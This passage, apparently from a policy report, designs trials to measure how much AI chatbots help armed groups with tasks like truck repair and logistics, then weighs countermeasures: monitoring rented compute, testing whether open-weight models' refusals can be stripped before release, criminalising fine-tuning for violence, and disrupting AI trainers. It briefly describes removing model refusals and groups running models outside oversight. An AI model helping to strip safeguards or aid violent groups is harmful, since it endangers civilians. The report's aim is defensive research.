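| Practice | Three days | Three rehearsals on separate days |
| Score | Whether the truck passes inspection, and how quickly | Share of supplies delivered on time |

For each task, researchers would randomly divide participants into three equal groups. All three would have the baseline sources, but the second would also have a current AI model and the third a human expert on a video call. Comparing the second and third groups would show how close a chatbot comes to a remote mentor. Including experienced participants would test whether AI helps people more if they can already carry out a plan, as the earlier comparison of trained and untrained groups suggested.

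On the fourth day, everyone would face a new problem. Half the participants in each group would keep their usual help, and the other half would work without AI or the expert. Comparing the halves would separate what people had learned from what they could do only with help. The assessors would not know what help each participant had received.

If 50 of 100 pairs repaired the truck with the baseline sources and 70 of 100 did so with AI during the practice period, the uplift would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 33. For the mechanics alone, with 50 pairs in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 39. If convoy scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 40 teams in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points.

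The researchers should decide in advance what result would justify action. One reasonable rule is to act if the whole interval for the uplift lies above 5 points. A rise from 50 to 55 percent is a 10 percent increase in successes, which matches the value of 0.10 used for u in the earlier formula if this task is the group's bottleneck. In the repair trial, an uplift of 20 points would meet the rule, but 10 points would not.

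Finding zero uplift would be only weakly reassuring, because the confidence interval would still extend to about 14 points. Ruling out an uplift of 5 points would take about 770 pairs in each group. The smaller trial is therefore better for detecting a large uplift than for showing that there is none.

Developers could add conventional violence to the risks they track and look for accounts that ask about suspicious combinations of subjects, without refusing to explain truck repair. Governments could pay for restricted trials that are closer to military work and run by army instructors. Paying the 1,320 participants $200 a day for four days would cost about $1 million, not including vehicles, experts and staff. A developer or a government testing institute could afford that, though a charity might not.

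#### Would the results predict fighting skill?

The repair task is a good stand-in for weapons upkeep, since both involve finding a fault, following instructions and testing the result, and the convoy is a fair stand-in for logistics. Neither is a good guide to small-unit tactics, because nobody is trying to stop the participants and they don't expect to die. An ethical trial could not reproduce the risks that the Nigerian motorcycle riders took.

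An army could check the tasks by giving them to units whose field exercise results it already knows. If the correlation between task scores and exercise results were 0.3, task scores would account for only 9 percent of the variation in exercise results, and researchers should not use them to draw conclusions about combat.

Even a strong correlation between how well units repair trucks and how well they fight would not show that AI help with repairs makes a group fight better. A unit may do both well because it has good sergeants, and a chatbot could improve an insurgent group's repairs without giving it leaders like them. A better test would be to give AI to some army units during their ordinary exercises and measure whether they perform better than units without it. The army would decide which results it could safely publish.

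### When a group runs the model itself

Account bans and regional rules do not work on an open-weight model that a group runs on its own computers. According to CSIS, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026, and the most recent uploads are probably not far behind the large companies' models. But the largest open-weight models need much more computing power than a few laptops can supply, so a group may have to use a weaker model or rent computers.

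When a group runs an open-weight model on rented equipment, the company hosting it can watch for abuse. Fishman wants these companies to employ analysts to do this, as the leading developers do. He accepts that this won't stop a group with its own equipment, but thinks it could slow down dangerous users. Hadley would also ask developers to try removing a model's refusals before they publish its files, and to report the results. If the refusals were easy to remove and the model was very capable, the developer might limit or cancel the release. This could affect future models but not those already in circulation.

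Fishman also wants Congress to clarify in criminal law that deliberately fine-tuning a model (training it further) for violence counts as premeditation, and that doing so for a designated foreign terrorist organisation counts as material support. Taxpayers would fund the investigations, and developers of the original models would face no new liability.

Such a law would hardly deter a commander already at war with his government, but it might deter a supporter abroad who prepares a model for him. The Nigerian case only partly supports such a law, because the factions reportedly used commercial services and their helpers provided training and accounts. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, since safety researchers sometimes modify models to test them.

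#### Supplies, defences and trainers

Supply controls work whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a manual. They work best on goods with few sellers and few legitimate uses. Commercial drones have many of both, and arrests in the Islamic State's supply network did not prevent its drone campaign. Such controls also burden sellers, as well as farmers and aid workers who need the same goods.

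The evidence for defences is stronger. Around Mosul, barricades and air strikes made vehicle bombs much less effective, and armed drone attacks in the east of the city fell after jammers arrived. Fishman recommends electronic countermeasures and simple physical barriers for likely targets. Governments and site owners would have to pay for these, which is harder in Borno than in a rich capital. Attackers also adapt, so barriers that work now may need to be changed later.

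Disrupting trainers fits the Nigerian evidence best, because both factions described people who taught them to use AI. There are fewer trainers than fighters, and trainers may have to cross borders, as the three Irishmen did before their arrest in Bogotá. Agencies could look for their travel, payments and equipment purchases without reading anyone's chatbot conversations. Because border police and intelligence services already do this work, much of the cost would be for teaching them what to look for.

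A group keeps some of what it has learned after its trainers leave, so it matters when governments intervene. Juelich wants them to find out which groups have already received AI training. Stopping an instructor before his first visit could prevent a group from setting up a unit. Once the unit exists, officials may achieve more by persuading its specialists to defect, which would remove experienced members and show investigators how the group uses its models.
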